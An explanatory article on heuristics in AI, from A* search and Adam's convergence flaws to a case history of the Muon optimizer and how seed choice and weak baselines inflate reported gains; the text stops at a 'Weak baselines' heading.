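# Heuristics in AI, and the gap between improving a model's performance and understanding why it improves

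## What a heuristic is, and what it takes to understand why one works

In artificial intelligence, a heuristic is a rule or method that tends to work but isn't guaranteed to. The word is nearly as old as the field. In his 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky used it for any method or trick that makes a problem-solving system more efficient. He thought a heuristic program could often be excused for failing on some problems if it worked well on a variety of others. By his figures, searching every path through a game of checkers involves about 10^40 move choices, and chess about 10^120. No program can search that many, so it needs heuristics to choose which paths to explore.

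Researchers now use "heuristic" for three different things. A search heuristic steers a program through a space of possible solutions, as in Minsky's games. A training recipe is a way of training a neural network that researchers found by trying things out and kept because it improved the results. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that trial and error produced most of the methods in use, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. A learned rule is a rule of thumb that forms inside a network during training. For example, a network that sorts photographs of animals might come to label anything standing on grass a cow, and nobody would know until they inspected the network.

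Most of the hard questions are about training recipes, but search heuristics are a better starting point because at least one of them has a complete explanation.

### A search heuristic with a proof

The problem is to find the cheapest path through a graph, meaning a set of points (nodes) with connections between them, each of which has a cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, described two camps. Mathematicians had algorithms that were sure to find the cheapest path but paid little attention to how much computing they took. Builders of heuristic programs used special knowledge of a problem to save computing, and generally could not promise the cheapest path. The algorithm A* (pronounced "A-star") joined the two. It gives every node n a score:

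f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. A* keeps a list of open nodes, which it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it takes the open node with the smallest f. If that node is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise A* expands the node by scoring the nodes one connection further on and adding them to the list. For road maps, Hart and colleagues suggested using the airline distance to the destination as h, since no road can be shorter.

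A small graph shows how much depends on h. A start S connects to A at cost 1 and to B at cost 4. From A to the goal G costs 5, and from B to G costs 1. The route through B is the best, at 5 in total against 6 through A. Set h(A) = 2 and compare two values of h(B):

| Step | With h(B) = 1 | With h(B) = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand S | f(A) = 1 + 2 = 3, f(B) = 4 + 1 = 5 | f(A) = 1 + 2 = 3, f(B) = 4 + 3 = 7 |
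| Expand A (smallest f) | f(G) = 6 by way of A | f(G) = 6 by way of A |
| Next choice | B, at 5; f(G) falls to 5 | G, at 6; the search ends |
| Path returned | S–B–G, cost 5 | S–A–G, cost 6 |

The true cost from B to the goal is 1. An estimate of 3 makes B look so unpromising that A* accepts the worse route without ever expanding B. Hart and colleagues proved the general rule: if h never overestimates the true remaining cost, at any node, A* finds a cheapest path. (They also required every connection to cost at least some fixed positive amount, so that the search cannot go on forever.)

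The proof uses the fact that, until A* stops, at least one open node lies on a best path and A* has already found a best route to that node. The node's g is therefore exact, and its h is no higher than the true remaining cost, so its f is at most the cost of the best path. If A* has reached the goal by a worse route, the goal's f is higher than the cost of the best path. A* picks the node with the smallest f, so it picks the node on the best path before the goal. In the left-hand column, that node is B, whose f is 5, while the goal's f is 6.

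The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With h(B) = 1.5, an overestimate, B scores 5.5 and A* still finds the best route. The overestimate would cause a wrong answer only if it raised B's score above that of the worse route. Underestimates are safe but can waste effort. Setting h to zero everywhere keeps the guarantee but gives A* no guidance. Setting h(A) to 5, the exact remaining cost, gives A a score of 6, so A* never expands it.

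A* has a guarantee, although heuristics are supposed to come without one. Minsky had already warned against treating "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof". The guarantee comes from combining A* with an estimate that meets the condition, and anyone can see in advance that airline distance does. Airline distance alone gives no guarantee, because a driver who always heads for the town nearest the destination may end up at a river with no bridge.

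### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The guide is the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight the opposite way:

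w ← w − η · g

where w is the weight, g its gradient, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a single weight and the loss (w − 3)², whose gradient is 2(w − 3). From w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes to 0.6, then 1.08, and closes in on 3. With a learning rate of 1 it jumps to 6, back to 0, and so on without end, and anything higher sends it further away each time. The learning rate is an example of a hyperparameter, a setting that the experimenter chooses and the network does not learn. For this toy loss a line of algebra gives the safe range. For a large network people mostly try several values and keep the best.

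In practice, each step uses a small sample of the data, called a batch, because computing the gradient over all the data would take too long. This version is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It usually includes momentum, which means that each step follows a running average of recent gradients.

In 1961, Minsky knew gradient descent as hill-climbing, which is the same method used to maximize rather than minimize. He liked that the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. But a climber can get stuck on a minor peak or wander across flat ground where small steps change nothing, and Minsky doubted that any one simple mechanism like this could produce a general problem-solver. The mathematical concern remains, because the classical guarantees cover convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and the loss of a deep network is not convex. As Simon and colleagues point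 out, gradient descent still works on deep networks better than classical theory can explain, so by the definition above it is a heuristic too.

Most large models use a more elaborate step. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, and Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the one that became standard. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. The update is

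w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two hyperparameters, β1 and β2, set how long the averages last. At the default β1 of 0.9, m keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step and takes one tenth from the new gradient; the default β2, for v, is 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so Adam also scales them up early in training to correct for that.

Adam's distinctive behavior comes mostly from dividing m by √v. If one weight has had gradients of 100 for a while and another has had gradients of 0.01, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both move by about one learning rate. If a weight's gradients keep flipping between +1 and −1, m is close to zero while √v stays near 1, so the weight hardly moves. Kingma and Ba called m/√v a signal-to-noise ratio, while acknowledging that they were using the term slightly loosely.

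AdamW changes one thing. Experimenters often pull all weights gently towards zero during training, in the hope that the network will do better on data outside its training set. One way is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss; another, weight decay, is to shrink each weight by a small fraction at every step. For plain SGD the two come to the same thing after a rescaling. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that for Adam they do not. The penalty becomes part of the gradient, Adam divides it by √v along with everything else, and so the weights with the largest gradients feel the least pull. AdamW takes the shrinking out of the division:

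w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this form and gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step then removes one ten-thousandth of every weight. On two sets of small images, Loshchilov and Hutter measured a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with the penalty.

### Four questions about a gain

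AI researchers constantly report results like that one, in which a change to a recipe raises the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). How well anyone understands such a result depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Is the gain real? It should survive a re-run, and a comparison in which the baseline, the existing method, gets as much tuning as the new one.
2. Which part of the method causes it? New methods often bundle several changes. The usual test is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part to see what the part contributes.
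3. By what mechanism? That is, through what chain of causes does the part change the result?
4. What does that mechanism predict in a case not yet tried?

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) names reproducibility, predictability and explainability as the criteria of scientific understanding, which largely overlap with the questions above. The question of which parts of a method improve performance deserves separate treatment because an ablation can answer it while leaving the mechanism entirely unexplained.

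The question about prediction is meant to identify post hoc explanations, which people propose after they know the result and have not yet tested on a new case. One example followed the first version of the AdamW paper, when the researcher Laurence Aitchison pointed out that a theory treating training as a statistical tracking problem naturally produces weight decay rather than the penalty. The theory may well be right, but it explained a result that was already known, and fitting a known result is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a new one.

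A* passes on all four. The gain is that it expands fewer nodes. That gain comes from h, since it disappears when h is zero. The mechanism is the one in the proof. Anyone could have predicted by hand, before running the search, that h(B) = 3 would produce the wrong path.

### Adam, useful and only partly explained

Adam does well on the first question, within limits. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, trained a language model of 50 million weights on a billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. Adam reached a loss of 3.683 and SGD 3.995, a gap of about 8%. SGD catches up or wins in some settings with small batches, and it did better on some image tasks. But Adam's advantage is solid for language models at the large batch sizes common in industry. Heilman and Mohanty (2026),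 in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, list BERT and GPT-3 among the models trained with Adam, and Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among those trained with AdamW.

Adam's original guarantee rested on a faulty proof. Kingma and Ba set out to prove that, on convex problems, Adam's average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights. They acknowledged that the proof did not extend to neural networks, where they relied on tests. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that the proof assumed, in effect, that Adam's step sizes can only shrink, when in fact they grow each time v falls.

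Their counterexample has one weight, x, kept between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is 3 at every third step and −1 at the other two. The slopes add up to +1 over three steps, so the total loss is lowest at x = −1, and gradient descent takes x there. Adam with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.1 takes x to +1, where the total loss is highest. Once its averages have settled, the steep slope moves x down by about 1.05 learning rates, and the two shallow ones move it up by about 0.76 and 0.97. The steep gradient increases its own divisor, which shrinks its step, and most of that increase has faded by the time Adam processes the shallow gradients.

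A β2 of 0.1 is far from anything people use, but the failure does not depend on it. Reddi and colleagues built similar examples for every pair of settings with β1 below the square root of β2, a range that includes all four of the language models above. Heilman and Mohanty have since built examples for every possible β1 and β2, and for AdamW as well. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because these proofs fix the settings first and then construct a problem on which they fail. Heilman and Mohanty also cite work showing that when the problem is fixed first, some settings do converge. Reddi and colleagues proposed a repaired version, AMSGrad, which uses the largest v so far and so cannot fail in this way. AMSGrad has the better theory, but Adam still seems to be more widely used.

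One explanation for why Adam beats SGD on language is that a few words are very common and most are rare. Another is that the layers of a transformer, the architecture of current language models, differ a great deal from one another. Zhang and colleagues tested both. They trained a model on human DNA, which has a vocabulary of five symbols that occur at similar rates (apart from a marker for unread bases), and Adam still beat SGD by about 11%. When they trained a transformer on images, SGD beat Adam by about 12%. They also repeated an earlier experiment with rare image classes, in which Adam had a clear advantage. Modernising the network and capping the size of the gradients removed about 93% of that advantage. Rare words and uneven layers may still contribute, but neither accounts for the gap alone.

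Ablation explains somewhat more. Zhang and colleagues used Adam for the language model's output layer and SGD for everything else, which closed 69% of the gap. This is good evidence of where in the network Adam matters most, but it doesn't explain why.

There has been some progress toward predicting which optimizer will do better. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reported that no earlier explanation could directly account for SGD overtaking Adam at small batch sizes. Zhang and colleagues propose a mathematical model that allows for it. The model uses simplified stand-ins for the two optimizers, and it implies that either SGD leads at small batches and Adam at large ones, or one of them leads throughout, depending partly on how the loss curves in different directions. Their experiments showed all of these patterns, but they matched each experiment to a pattern only after seeing its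 results. A harder test would be to measure the curvature for a new combination of data and network and predict the winner before training.

Adam is useful even to people who can answer only the first question. An engineer training a language model of a familiar design with large batches needs to know which optimizer gives the lower loss in that setting, and repeated comparisons have settled that. An explanation of why Adam works would matter more to someone with a new kind of data or an unusual network. Someone using A* can check a condition on h before starting, but Adam has no such condition, so this person has to train with both optimizers and compare the results, which takes little compute for a small model and a great deal for a large one.

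## Case history: the Muon optimizer, adopted before it was explained

Muon is an optimizer that Keller Jordan and several collaborators released in late 2024. AdamW was then the usual choice for training language models, and many proposed replacements had failed to displace it. Within a year of Muon's first result, two Chinese companies had trained large language models with it, although nobody had a well-tested explanation of why it worked. Several groups have since proposed explanations, but other groups' experiments are hard to reconcile with some of them.

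### How Muon changes the weights

Adam scales the step for each weight separately. But the weights of a hidden layer (a layer between the network's input and its output) form a grid of numbers, a matrix, and the layer multiplies that matrix by a list of inputs to produce a list of outputs. Muon treats the matrix as a single object. At each training step it does the following:

1. It updates the momentum with the new gradient, as SGD does. The result is the momentum matrix, B, which has the same shape as the layer's weights.
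2. It splits B into directions. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, B = U S Vᵀ, which expresses it as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its strength is its singular value. U and V hold the patterns, and S holds the strengths.
3. It sets every singular value to about 1, which leaves O = U Vᵀ. Mathematicians call this orthogonalizing the matrix.
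4. It moves the weights: W ← W − η · O.

Suppose B is the diagonal matrix diag(10, 0.1), whose singular values are 10 and 0.1. SGD with momentum would move the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon would move them equally far in both.

Adam would do the same here, but only because the two directions are in separate entries of the matrix. The matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) also has singular values of 10 and 0.1, but each of its entries mixes the two directions. If the gradients are steady, Adam turns each entry into roughly 1. A matrix of four 1s has singular values of 2 and 0, so the step loses the weak direction. Muon produces 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which gives both directions the same strength.

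Computing the decomposition exactly at every step would take far too long. Muon gets close to U Vᵀ with a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, something GPUs do very fast. It works because the product B Bᵀ B has the same U and V as B, but with every singular value cubed. Adding up suitable multiples of B, B Bᵀ B and the next such product therefore applies a polynomial to each singular value and leaves the directions alone. Muon first divides B by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies this polynomial five times:

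x ← 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

| Round | From 1 | From 0.1 | From 0.01 | From 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The singular values need not settle at 1, and even one that starts at 1 drops to 0.70. The polynomial 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵ does make them settle at 1, but it at most doubles a small value in each round, so 0.001 reaches only 0.03 after five rounds. Jordan's team found by trial that errors of up to about 0.3 on either side of 1 did no visible harm to training, a result they called surprising. They gave up accuracy to make small values grow faster. In the diag(10, 0.1) example, which starts from 1 and 0.01 after the division, both values end at about 0.70, so the ratio is still 1:1.

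Other details also came from trial and error. Muon trains only the matrices in the hidden layers, and AdamW trains everything else, including the input and output layers. Jordan's team had a theoretical reason to treat the input layer differently, but they used AdamW for the output layer only because it performed better. They also found that Muon works better on a transformer's query, key and value matrices (which control how the model relates one word to another) when it processes them separately instead of as one joined matrix.

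Muon adds little arithmetic to a training step. The increase is at most a fraction T · m / N of the normal amount, where T is the number of rounds, m the width of the model and N the number of tokens in a batch. For the small model on which Jordan's team developed Muon, that is 5 × 768 / 524,288, or 0.7%. For Llama 405B, a model several thousand times larger, it would be 0.5%.

### A speed record as evidence

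The main early evidence for Muon came from a contest to train a small language model in the least time. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and train until the model's loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. The record table in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. A better learning rate and a different way of encoding word positions cut the record to 31.4 minutes in June. Muon cut it to 24.9 minutes on October 4, and improvements to Muon cut it to 22.3 a week later.

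In a write-up later that year, Jordan's team dated the switch from AdamW to October 15 and put the gain in training speed at 35%. The table implies 26% for the first Muon entry and 41% for the two entries together, so the figure depends on which changes one counts. Jordan's *Muon optimizer*, the page for the released code, reports a gain of more than 30% in sample efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data) for less than 3% more running time. In the write-up, a larger model with 1.5 billion weights reached the level of GPT-2 XL on a sentence-completion test in 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW.

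Jordan argued that a contest record is better evidence than the usual comparison in a paper. Many published optimizers beat AdamW in their inventors' experiments but were never adopted, and Jordan blamed this mostly on poor tuning of AdamW. In a contest, the baseline is the previous record, which other people have already tuned. Anyone who doubts Muon can also switch back to AdamW and try to beat the record. AdamW takes less time per step than Muon, so anyone who found AdamW settings that learned as much per step would take the record. At the time of the write-up, seven researchers had set 12 further records, all with Muon.

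This is a strong argument that the gain is real, at least for one small model and one target loss. The argument probably gets weaker as the contest goes on, because entrants adjust the rest of the recipe to suit Muon with each new record. Someone who swaps AdamW back in a year later then has to retune much more than the optimizer. Luck also matters more, because favorable random starting weights can decide a close race. *Leaderboard*, a record table for a later track of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes, calls for statistically significant evidence that an entry reached the target.

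Contest records also explain little, because an entrant has to show that a change saves time but not why it does. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time had fallen to 2 minutes 20 seconds by about October 2025, and many of the latest improvements appeared only in the repository.

### Adoption

Jordan's team asked why setting the singular values to 1 should help. Their first answer was "It just is OK?", with a citation to a 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer. Shazeer had found that several variants of one part of the transformer improved its results. He offered no explanation and credited their success to "divine benevolence".

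After the joke, they offered two more serious suggestions. The first was a mathematical link to an older optimizer called Shampoo, whose step is exactly U Vᵀ when its memory of past gradients is removed. The second came from inspecting the updates that SGD and Adam produce for transformers, in which a few directions were much stronger than all the others. The team speculated that some of the weak directions matter for learning and that Muon helps by strengthening them.

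Orthogonalizing gradients is an older idea than Muon. Carlson and colleagues did it in 2015, and Tuddenham and colleagues tried it on neural networks again in 2022. In the 2022 study's best set-up, well-tuned SGD with momentum still performed better. The 2022 method orthogonalized each gradient and then averaged the results, whereas Muon averages the gradients first, which Jordan's team found to work better. The two methods have much the same mathematical motivation, so it would have been a poor guide to which one was worth using.

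Large developers adopted Muon quickly. Technical reports describe its use in Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (July 2025), and in GLM-4.5 (August 2025). Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, list DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.8-Flash as 2026 examples of models trained with Muon or similar optimizers. PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, now includes Muon, with three options for scaling the step, one from Jordan's code, one from Moonshot and one from the theorist Jeremy Bernstein.

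Jordan's write-up had left open whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights, and these models show that it does. It is harder to know how much Muon gains over AdamW at that size, because measuring this would require training such a large model twice, once with each optimizer. Moonshot also had to add a second technique, QK-Clip, to stop some of the numbers inside Kimi K2's attention layers from growing too large.

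### Four explanations

The most mathematically developed explanation treats Muon as steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss most among steps of a given size. The best step depends on how one measures size. With ordinary distance, it follows the gradient. If size means the largest change to any single weight, the best step moves every weight by the same amount, which is roughly what Adam does. If size means the step's largest singular value (its spectral norm), the best step is U Vᵀ.

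With the gradient diag(10, 0.1), a step of strength 1 in the strong direction lowers the loss by about 10 units. Adding a step of strength 1 in the weak direction lowers it by another 0.1 and leaves the spectral norm, the step's largest singular value, at 1. So Muon's formula follows from choosing the spectral norm. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that this doesn't explain why the spectral norm should work better than the norm that corresponds to Adam.

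Their own explanation is that Muon learns rare facts better. They first tested where in the network Muon helps. A model with 160 million weights reached a loss of 3.92 after 10,000 steps with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices closed 9% of that gap, while using it for the value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers closed 94%. Earlier research had identified this second group as where transformers store facts.

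Under the proposed mechanism, a layer's weights are approximately a sum of stored facts, each linking one pattern to another, such as the United Nations headquarters to New York City. Facts that appear often in the training data produce large singular values in the gradient and rare facts produce small ones, so SGD learns the common facts first. Muon gives every direction the same strength. Adam falls between the two, because it can balance facts that occupy separate entries of the matrix but may fail when they overlap, as in the matrix with 5.05 and 4.95 above.

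To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, a few of whom appeared very often and most only rarely. All the optimizers did well on the people who appeared often, but Muon did much better than Adam on the rare ones. This is good evidence, because the experiment varied how often each person appeared and Muon's advantage appeared where the explanation predicts. It is less clear how much of Muon's gain on ordinary text comes from the same source. The accompanying proof covers a one-layer network in which the patterns for different facts are at right angles to each other.

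Several of the same researchers later gave an account based on curvature. The loss after a step depends on the slope, but also on how quickly the slope changes along the way:

decrease in loss ≈ gain from the slope − ½ · (length of step)² · (curvature along the step)

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, measured each term while training a model with 124 million weights. They compared the two optimizers at points where the models had the same validation loss (the loss on data outside the training set). The gains from the slope and the lengths of the steps were similar, but the curvature along Adam's steps was higher by an average factor of 1.76. (Sharpness is a different measure, the largest curvature in any direction.) On artificial data, the difference between the optimizers grew as the researchers made some symbols rarer, which fits the explanation about rare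 facts.

The measurements came from models trained separately with each optimizer, so the models had different weights even when their losses matched. Muon's steps may point in flatter directions, or Muon may have led its model to a flatter region, where Adam's steps would also have met less curvature. Measuring both optimizers' steps from the same weights would distinguish between these explanations.

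In the fourth account, Shen and colleagues picture the loss as a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently toward the best weights. Gradient descent slows down as the slope gets gentler, but Muon doesn't, because it sets the singular values of its update to 1 however small the gradient is. This helps along the valley floor but causes trouble near the end.

The loss (w − 3)² from the earlier example shows the problem in a simple case. With a single weight, Muon always moves the weight up or down by exactly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.4, the weight climbs from 0 to 2.8 in seven steps, goes to 3.2, and then alternates between 2.8 and 3.2 forever. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate settles at 3, as before. Muon can settle too, but only if the experimenter lowers the learning rate at the right pace.

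This account suggests starting with Muon and finishing with AdamW. Shen and colleagues tried that on a model with 250 million weights. Runs that switched after 16,000, 18,000 or 19,000 of 20,000 steps ended with a lower loss than runs that used Muon throughout, including ones that lowered the learning rate on a standard schedule. They present the switch as a consequence of their analysis, which makes it a prediction rather than just a fit to known results, though it has so far been tested at only one model size. The analysis concerns a much simpler problem than language modeling, and its most detailed part leaves out momentum.

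### Replacing the singular values with noise

If it matters that Muon makes the singular values equal, making them unequal should hurt performance. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with an optimizer called Kaon, which keeps the directions U and V but replaces the singular values with what is effectively random noise. The noise comes from repeatedly applying another polynomial, x ← 4.1x(1 − x²)², which is chaotic, so two values that start close together soon end up far apart. After five rounds, 0.10 becomes about 0.15 while 0.11 becomes about 0.41.

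Shumaylov and colleagues describe Kaon as an absurd optimizer, built to make a point. It closely matched Muon on a small language model across a range of learning rates, with three runs for each setting. They also proved that an optimizer with random singular values has a classical convergence guarantee, under the usual assumption of a smooth loss.

One could object that random values are equal on average. Over many steps a strong direction and a weak one get about the same total push, so Kaon may just be a noisy version of Muon. But their other optimizer, Freon, doesn't have that excuse. It raises each singular value to a power, 1 − 2c. A c of 0 gives SGD and a c of ½ gives Muon. Anything higher reverses the order, so that the weakest directions get the largest steps. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, had explored the other side of Muon a few months earlier,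 with powers between 0 and 1 that only partly flatten the singular values. On diag(10, 0.1), before any overall rescaling, the options look like this:

| Method | Power | New singular values | Strong : weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 1 | 10, 0.1 | 100 : 1 |
| Partial flattening | ½ | 3.16, 0.32 | 10 : 1 |
| Partial flattening | ¼ | 1.78, 0.56 | 3.2 : 1 |
| Muon | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 : 1 |
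| Freon, c = ⅔ | −⅓ | 0.46, 2.15 | 1 : 4.6 |
| Freon, c = ¾ | −½ | 0.32, 3.16 | 1 : 10 |
| Freon, c = 1 | −1 | 0.1, 10 | 1 : 100 |

Freon with c near ⅔ did about as well as Muon, and a wide range of other values of c came close. Shrinking the large singular values does seem to matter. An optimizer that deleted the top few percent of them and left the rest unchanged did better than SGD, though much worse than Muon.

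Shumaylov and colleagues propose that Muon's advantage is that one learning rate suits it throughout training. They studied a simple model in which only the last layer learns, and gave each optimizer the best possible step size at every step. Under these conditions, plain gradient descent beat Muon. But gradient descent's best step size varied so much from one step to the next that no practical schedule could follow it, while Muon's stayed nearly constant. This would explain why so many different treatments of the singular values do equally well. But the evidence comes mainly from the simple model, which they found does not describe GPT-2's training well.

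### Where the findings conflict

Kaon and Freon contradict the strong version of the steepest-descent explanation, in which Muon works because it follows the spectral norm exactly. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that steepest descent under any norm that depends only on the singular values never reverses their order. Freon reverses their order whenever c is above ½, and it still works. The results are consistent with a weaker version, in which Muon helps by stopping a few directions from dominating and the exact singular values hardly matter. Jordan's team had seen a hint of this in 2024, when errors of 0.3 in those values made no difference.

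Kaon and Freon don't rule out the explanation based on rare facts, because both give weak directions a bigger share of each step than SGD would, as that explanation requires. Training Kaon on the invented biographies would test the explanation directly. If Kaon learned facts about the common people as well as Muon did, but not facts about the rare ones, and still matched Muon on ordinary text, then rare facts would not be the main reason for Muon's success.

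An ablation from July 2026 looks like a contradiction of Kaon but isn't one. An independent researcher, Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained tiny transformers on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. Such models often memorize their training examples first and only much later start to get new ones right, a delayed jump known as grokking. Muon multiplies its orthogonalized step by a scale factor that depends on the shape of the matrix, and Wang switched the orthogonalization and the factor on and off separately. These are the average numbers of steps until the model got 95% of new examples right:

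| Version | Steps to first reach 95% | Steps to stay there |
|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scale factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Orthogonalization clearly matters here, but the baseline is raw momentum, which keeps the unequal singular values produced by the gradients. Kaon doesn't use raw momentum either. In both studies, replacing the singular values worked better than leaving them unchanged, and Wang did not test random ones.

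The same experiments included a version with one Newton-Schulz round instead of five, which flattens the singular values only slightly. It first reached 95% after 1,544 steps, sooner than full Muon, but then often collapsed, and took 3,136 steps to reach 95% and stay there. It would have looked like an improvement if only the first crossing had been recorded. Muon's lead over AdamW also varied with the task. On modular subtraction, full Muon was slower than AdamW, apparently because of the scale factor, since orthogonalization alone did about as well as AdamW.

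The most serious disagreement is over whether Muon beats AdamW. Qi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight model for 200,000 steps and found no significant advantage for Muon. They suspected that earlier comparisons had favored Muon by giving it separate learning rates for matrices and for other weights, while Adam often had one rate for everything. So they gave every optimizer a separate learning rate for matrices and tried about ten values in the final search. They also turned off weight decay and left out QK-Clip and similar aids. Muon was far more stable than SGD with momentum. But partial flattening, with a power of ¼, did better than Muon, and every method improved when it started from Adam's scaled step instead of raw momentum.

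The preference for partial flattening also conflicts, though probably only slightly, with the results for Freon, which did best when it went past Muon in the opposite direction. Shumaylov and colleagues found that a wide range of powers performed almost equally well, so the best value could easily change with the data or the length of training.

The disagreement about AdamW is harder to dismiss. After 10,000 steps, the study of rare facts found a gap of 0.36 in loss between Muon and Adam, on a model of nearly the same size. Some of the disagreement could come from weight decay, which Qi and colleagues removed to keep the comparison simple, although people who train large models normally use it. Some could come from the length of training. The model Qi and colleagues trained processed about 98 billion tokens, or nearly 800 for each weight. If Muon is fast early and slow late, as Shen and colleagues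 argue, a short run would show a large advantage that might disappear in a long one. The cleanest test would be to train both optimizers in the same set-up, with and without weight decay, in separate runs of different lengths, each with its own learning-rate schedule. Tuning matters as well. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* puts Muon among the fastest optimizers, but finds that speedups over well-tuned baselines shrink to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

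## Re-runs under equal conditions: how many reported gains are real

The finding that Muon's speedup over AdamW shrinks to about 1.1 times comes from a re-run, in which researchers test other people's methods side by side with the same data and models and comparable tuning. Sometimes they find that the new method was never better than the old one, so there is no gain to explain. An apparent gain can arise without dishonesty. The inventors may have tuned the baseline badly or not at all, reported the luckiest of many runs, chosen a benchmark that happened to suit their method, or compared the methods before training had ended.

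### The best of many runs

Training involves many random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes all of them, so training again with a different seed gives a slightly different score.

If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve, the best of 10 runs beats the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. If a method averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, its best run out of 10 will score about 83%, and its best out of 20 nearly 84%. Anyone who compares that run with a typical run of an equally good baseline will see a false gain of three or four points. The same thing happens if 20 teams each try a useless change and only the team with the highest score publishes, or if one team tries ten learning rates for its own method and one for the baseline, even when all ten work equally well.

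Averaging over seeds removes the bias, but small gains need a lot of runs. With n runs of each method, the noise in the difference between the two averages is s√(2/n). A gain of size d has to be about 2.8 times that noise for the usual statistical test to detect it four times out of five, so

n ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

If s is 5 points, confirming a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes nearly 100. Few researchers do anywhere near that many. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found repeated training runs in 10 of them. On the tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, the 95% confidence interval around a method's average score was plus or minus 90% of that score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds were too few to tell which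 method was best.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares two reinforcement-learning methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It reports the score of every run, so readers can see how much one lucky seed can affect the result.

| Seed | Baseline (DrGRPO) | New method (Sign) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 82.18 | 93.63 | 11.45 |
| 43 | 81.88 | 84.08 | 2.20 |
| 44 | 80.89 | 84.61 | 3.72 |
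| 45 | 81.73 | 82.64 | 0.91 |
| 46 | 82.11 | 84.15 | 2.04 |

A paper that used only seed 42, a popular default, would have reported a gain of more than 11 points. The average gain across the other four seeds was 2.2 points. That smaller gain is probably real, because the worst Sign run beat every baseline run, including two extra ones with other seeds. But on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, Sign averaged 29.3%, below the baseline's 32.3%.

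The seed's effect also depends on what one measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one recipe for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The scores differed more between seeds than between any of the recipes or data sets in the study, but all three models always reasoned in Greek, at about the same length.

### Weak baselines

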